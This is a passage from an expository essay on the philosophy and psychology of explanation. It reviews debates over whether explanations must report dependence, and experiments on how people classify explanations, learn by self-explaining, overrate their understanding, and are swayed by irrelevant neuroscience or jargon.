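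She also argues that some explanations work by showing that the alternative is impossible. The volume of an ideal gas is proportional to its temperature, and would reach zero at about −273 degrees Celsius. A volume can't be negative, so there is no lower temperature. Lewis had discussed a similar case, in which a collapsing star stops collapsing because a law of physics rules out any denser state. He said this explanation does give causal information, namely that nothing caused the collapse to stop.

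These cases are not equally strong. The analogy with wanting tells the customer what depends on what. If she turns up the setting, the furnace will work longer and the house will get warmer. She doesn't learn how the furnace does this, but the realist never required her to learn everything. The argument about the gas is a good reason to believe there is a lowest temperature, but the shrinking of the gas isn't why there is one. Taylor replies that showing why things couldn't have been otherwise is showing why they are as they are. The case of the boxer who had agreed to lose is a reason to doubt this. The agreement meant he couldn't win, yet he lost because of the punch.

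The rule about tackles seems to work as an explanation because the referee follows it. If nobody had ever enforced the rule, it would not explain why the player left the field. Taylor can say that people don't need to be told about the enforcement, but this may be only because they already know about it.

The counties are the best case. The size of a county doesn't give anybody cancer, and it doesn't make the rate high rather than low. A realist can point out that the pattern still depends on size, since the extreme rates would disappear if each of these counties had a million inhabitants. But this dependence is mathematical, and rather different from the relations Kim had in mind, such as causation and the dependence of wholes on their parts. A realist who accepts it can keep the reporting claim, but only in a weaker form, because an explanation could then report many more relations.

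Taylor prefers to say that some explanations succeed by reporting what depends on what, and others succeed in other ways. Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion would then lose its main support, because an explanation that doesn't report a cause can't be matched with one.

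## Experiments on explaining and understanding

Philosophers often defend a theory of explanation with an example that they expect everyone to classify the same way. Craver, for instance, has used a computer simulation of the human nervous system that is too complicated for anyone to follow. If the simulation is an explanation, then an explanation doesn't have to make sense to anybody. Researchers can ask other people whether they would call it an explanation. Researchers have also tested whether explaining helps people understand, and whether people can tell when they understand.

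### What people call an explanation

In *Intelligibility is Necessary for Scientific Explanation, but Accuracy May Not Be*, Braverman, Clevenger and colleagues recruited 297 people online and kept the answers of 259 after removing repeat entries. Each person read three short stories in which a scientist describes or simulates how something came about, such as life or the experience of color. The stories differed in whether anyone could make sense of the scientist's account and whether it was true. Readers then rated, from −3 to +3, how far they agreed that the account "constitutes an explanation".

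| What the story says about the account | Average rating, fewer than five college science courses | Average rating, five or more |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist understands from it how the thing really happened | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| The scientist understands from it a way the thing could have happened | 1.31 | 0.97 |
| The same, but the account later turns out to be false | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| It is a text too complex for anyone to follow | −0.71 | −0.73 |
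| It is a text about properties nobody can conceive of | −0.86 | −1.10 |
| It is a simulation too complex for anyone to follow | −0.61 | −0.37 |

People with little science training gave lower ratings both when nobody could follow the account and when it was false. This is close to Kim's view that an explanation has to report something real and also improve what someone knows. People trained in science also rated the false account lower than the true one, but there were only 22 ratings of the false account and 26 of the true one, and the difference could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that they don't care about accuracy.

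Braverman and colleagues compared an explanation to a solvent. A liquid that can dissolve salt is a solvent even if nobody ever puts salt in it, and perhaps a text is likewise an explanation if it could make sense of an event, whether or not it ever does. Further experiments, published in 2014 by Jonathan Waskan and four others from the group, did not support this comparison well. In their stories, a scientist builds a model of what causes bursts of gamma rays in a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist uses the model to understand the bursts. In another, nobody has done so yet, although a competent scientist could. In a third, the model predicts the bursts well but is too complex for anyone to understand them from it. Readers agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation in the first version than in either of the others. Scientists gave the same pattern of answers as other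 readers.

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, point out a weakness in these stories. In some of them, the scientist came to understand the bursts by finding large-scale patterns in the simulations, while in the version without understanding nobody had found such patterns yet. Readers may have thought that the patterns made the model an explanation, and that the understanding was only a sign that the patterns existed.

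To avoid this, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo kept what the explainer says the same and used an indirect method. It relies on the *side-effect effect*, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in 2003. A vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he cares only about profits, not the environment. The program goes ahead and harms the environment. People tend to say that he harmed it intentionally. If the program helps the environment and he gives the same answer, they tend to say that he did not help it intentionally. People are also more likely to say he *knew* the program would harm the environment than that he knew it would help. Kevin Uttich and Lombrozo proposed that people learn more about someone's mind when he breaks a norm than when he keeps to it, because he must have had a reason strong enough to outweigh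 the norm.

If people are also more likely to say that the vice-president *explained* something when the program breaks a norm, their judgments about explanation probably depend on what they think is in the characters' minds. In the stories about the environment, the program always raises carbon emissions by 25 percent, and the vice-president gives the same account of how. Only the industry's limit changes, from 45 percent in one version to 5 percent in the other.

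A first experiment with 209 people showed that the effect extends to understanding. When the program broke a norm, readers agreed more strongly that the chairman understood why the side effect would occur. In a second experiment, 292 people also rated from 1 to 7 whether the vice-president had offered an explanation. The average rating was 5.80 when the program broke a norm and 5.46 when it didn't. For the chairman's understanding, the averages were 5.30 and 4.66.

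These differences are small. To check that a broken norm doesn't simply raise every rating, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked how likely it was that a faulty audio recorder in the next room had captured the conversation. The broken norm did not significantly change that rating. But ratings rose by 0.18 standard deviations for the recorder and about 0.22 for the explanation, so the control question does little to show that the effect is specific to explanation.

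The third experiment is more convincing. The researchers told 382 people outright whether the vice-president and the chairman each understood why the program would do harm. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that the vice-president had offered an explanation, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

| | Chairman understood | Chairman did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president understood | 5.70 | 4.78 |
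| Vice-president did not understand | 3.93 | 3.08 |

Once readers knew who understood what, it made no difference overall whether the program broke a norm (4.40 against 4.33), so the effect in the second experiment probably came from readers' guesses about understanding. The speaker's understanding mattered more than the listener's. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo had not expected this, since theories that tie explanation to understanding are usually about the listener. Going by this result, many people would hesitate to say that Newman's four-year-old had explained flight if she recited her lesson about airplanes to an adult who then understood it.

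Readers don't require the listener to understand before they call something an explanation. On average they agreed, though not strongly (4.78), that a vice-president who knew what he was talking about had offered an explanation to a chairman who didn't follow it. Most people would probably also say that Jon offers an explanation when he gives an accurate lecture that is too difficult for his class.

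Hempel could accept most of this. He could agree that whether one person explains something *to* another depends on both of them, and still hold that an argument from laws explains an event whoever hears it. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo partly answered this objection in a supplementary study of 1,253 people, some of whom rated whether the vice-president's words "amounted to" an explanation. The broken norm raised ratings by about a third of a point, with no significant difference between the two wordings.

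How people use the word "explanation" does not settle what explanation is. Most people called Venus a star for centuries, and a survey of their usage would not have revealed that it was a planet. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo accept that their data don't show how anyone ought to classify explanations. But the surveys do weaken arguments that appeal to how competent speakers use the word, such as the claim that the simulation of the nervous system is *obviously* an explanation. If most competent speakers wouldn't call it one, the argument needs another premise. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo add that a definition too far from ordinary usage may turn out to define something else, and that philosophers can use the surveys to look for biases they probably share with everyone.

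### Learning by explaining

Surveys about a word can't show whether explaining helps people understand. In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues found that physics students who solved problems well had explained their textbook's worked examples to themselves more than weaker students had. This left open whether explaining had helped them or good students just like to explain. So in 1994 Chi and other colleagues gave 24 eighth-graders a text about blood circulation. They prompted 14 to explain each line to themselves, and the other 10 read the text twice. The prompted students learned more, and those who explained most were the most likely to end up with a correct picture of how blood moves around the body.

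Both groups had read the same sentences, so the prompted students did not gain more because they were told more. This counts against the idea that understanding is a matter of receiving a correct explanation, and it supports Newman's view that a person has to connect the parts herself. Khalifa could still say that the prompted students came to know more, since they worked out things that weren't in the text.

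Twenty-four children is a small sample, but later research has also found the effect. In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons and found that learners prompted to explain had an average advantage of 0.55 standard deviations. This means the average prompted learner does better than about 70 percent of those who aren't prompted. In mathematics, Bethany Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found small to moderate gains on immediate tests in 2017, but much less evidence that the gains last or that the method works in ordinary classrooms.

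Joseph Williams and Lombrozo tried to find out why explaining helps. In a 2010 study, people looked at pictures of two kinds of robots. A rule about body shape sorted most of the robots correctly, and a less obvious rule about their feet sorted all of them. People who explained why each robot might belong to its kind discovered the rule about the feet more often than people who described the robots carefully. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), explaining helps partly because it makes people look for the structure that different cases share. Kitcher would have expected this, since he thinks explaining an event means fitting it into a pattern that covers many others.

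Looking for broad patterns can also mislead. In 2013 Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder had people learn categories whose patterns had exceptions. Those who explained as they went learned the categories less well, because they kept looking for a broad pattern and applied it too widely. Someone who insists on a single answer to why a rose and a fire hydrant are the same color makes a similar mistake. So explaining leads people to look for unity, but the experiments give no reason to think that the unity is always there.

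### The zipper and the snow

People may also misjudge how well they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on this, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarizes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

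People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so it isn't just general overconfidence.

Part of the reason may be that most people know what a zipper is for and can see its teeth, and mistake this for knowing how it works. The question is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" A lecture on radio waves would not help. If people at first rate how well they could *use* a device, that rating may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding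 in the Sciences* repeats another suggestion, that people feel they know whatever they could easily look up.

Later experiments have repeated the drop, but they raise a question about what it means. Meyers and colleagues asked 240 people to rate six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. Two more experiments, with 327 and 264 people, added a comparison group who explained nothing. In all three, people who had tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about things they had not explained. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they were less sure that they understood how snow forms.

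Thinking about zippers doesn't reveal gaps in people's knowledge of snow, so the lower rating after a failed explanation probably doesn't just reflect a more accurate view of what they know about that one device. It may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, which could make some people underrate what they know. The experiments also require people to put their understanding into words. A mechanic who can fix any zipper but writes badly would do poorly, as would Lipton's planetarium visitor, who understands the motion of Mars but may be unable to say what she has understood.

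### Irrelevant neuroscience

People can also be too easily satisfied with other people's explanations. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble imagining someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some readers saw either explanation with an added remark that brain scans trace the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which doesn't explain why it happens.

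Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, review the original results from Weisberg's team, who tested 81 novices, 22 students of cognitive neuroscience and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students but not to the experts, and it made the experts like good explanations less.

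Scurich and Shniderman report in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014) that most attempts to repeat this had failed. They found instead that people considered a neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with what they already believed, and judged the same study harshly when it didn't. A later meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people did find a mild effect among laypeople.

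Väth and colleagues had been running a version of the experiment with biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen since 2008. Each of 887 students rated one of the explanations of the finding about other people's knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

These students found the good explanation most satisfying when it came without the brain scans. But they all rated the same finding, and the results varied a lot from year to year. Väth and colleagues then ran an online study with 430 people, using all 18 of Weisberg's findings. Good explanations again got higher ratings than bad ones, but the difference was surprisingly small. Neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones.

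Features other than references to the brain also make explanations appealing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists studies in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that only add an empty label. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people. Participants found explanations with jargon more satisfying even though they understood them less well. Cruz and Lombrozo concluded that laypeople assume the jargon fills a gap in the explanation.

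That assumption has some basis, because technical words often stand for a mechanism that an expert could describe. But a reader who makes it is in much the same position as Pritchard's boy, who takes the fire chief's word that faulty wiring burned down the house. The boy has some reason to believe that somebody understands the fire, and he may mistake this for understanding it himself.

### Can the feeling of understanding be trusted?

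Trout (2002) argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the feeling of understanding is no sign that an explanation is good. Alchemists surely had this feeling, and so did Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout traced the feeling largely to two biases that psychologists had documented well before Rozenblit and Keil.

Someone who explains an event also knows how it turned out, so hindsight can easily make the event seem to have been predictable all along. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao, and afterwards asked them to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the things they thought had happened, and after three to six months 84 percent of them showed this bias.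 Trout suggests demonstrating it by telling a colleague that a person in trouble is more likely to get help if more people are watching. The colleague will explain why this is obvious, and you can then reveal that experiments found the opposite.

The second bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and colleagues asked people general questions, such as which cause of death is most common, and had them state the odds that they were right. When people put the odds at 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, not the 99 percent those odds imply. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time. Trout thinks people use the same confidence to decide when to stop looking for an explanation, so they often stop too early.

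He concludes that in explanation there is "no substitute for simply being (approximately) right". He also thinks that people can learn without any feeling of insight. In one kind of experiment, listeners recognized words faster in voices they had heard before, without knowing that they were learning the voices. But recognizing a voice is different from understanding why something happens, so this example shows only that some knowledge comes without a feeling of insight.

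Trout's figures support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. He denies that the feeling of understanding is even positively correlated with good explanation. But the surest people in Fischhoff's study were right more often than those a little less sure, and in the neuroscience studies even novices found good explanations more satisfying than circular ones. So the feeling seems to be some evidence of a good explanation, though much weaker evidence than it appears to the person who has it.

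Trout's other argument is that if the feeling is reliable only when someone already has a good theory, it contributes nothing of its own. Grimm accepts that people's capacity to see how things depend on one another is reliable only if their background beliefs are good, but he doesn't think that makes it useless. He compares it to eyesight, which is reliable only in good light but still lets people learn a great deal. But the comparison is limited, because people usually notice when a room is dark, while Galen had no way of noticing that his theory of black bile was false.

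De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, answered Trout by defending a pragmatic notion of understanding that he thinks matters to knowledge. On the account he developed later, understanding is a skill in using a theory, which other people can test without asking how it feels. Trout can agree, since he objects to the feeling of understanding and not to every notion of it. Newman's question about the hang-glider was such a test, and his daughter would have failed it however confident she felt.

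In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), Petri Ylikoski argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists, like other people, overestimate the depth of their understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that every scientific explanation leaves something out, and that this alone doesn't put scientists under an illusion if they treat their explanations as provisional. He recommends that they state their theories as formal models, in which gaps are easier to see, and preregister their studies, which means recording their hypotheses and methods before they collect the data. The record of what they expected also guards against hindsight.
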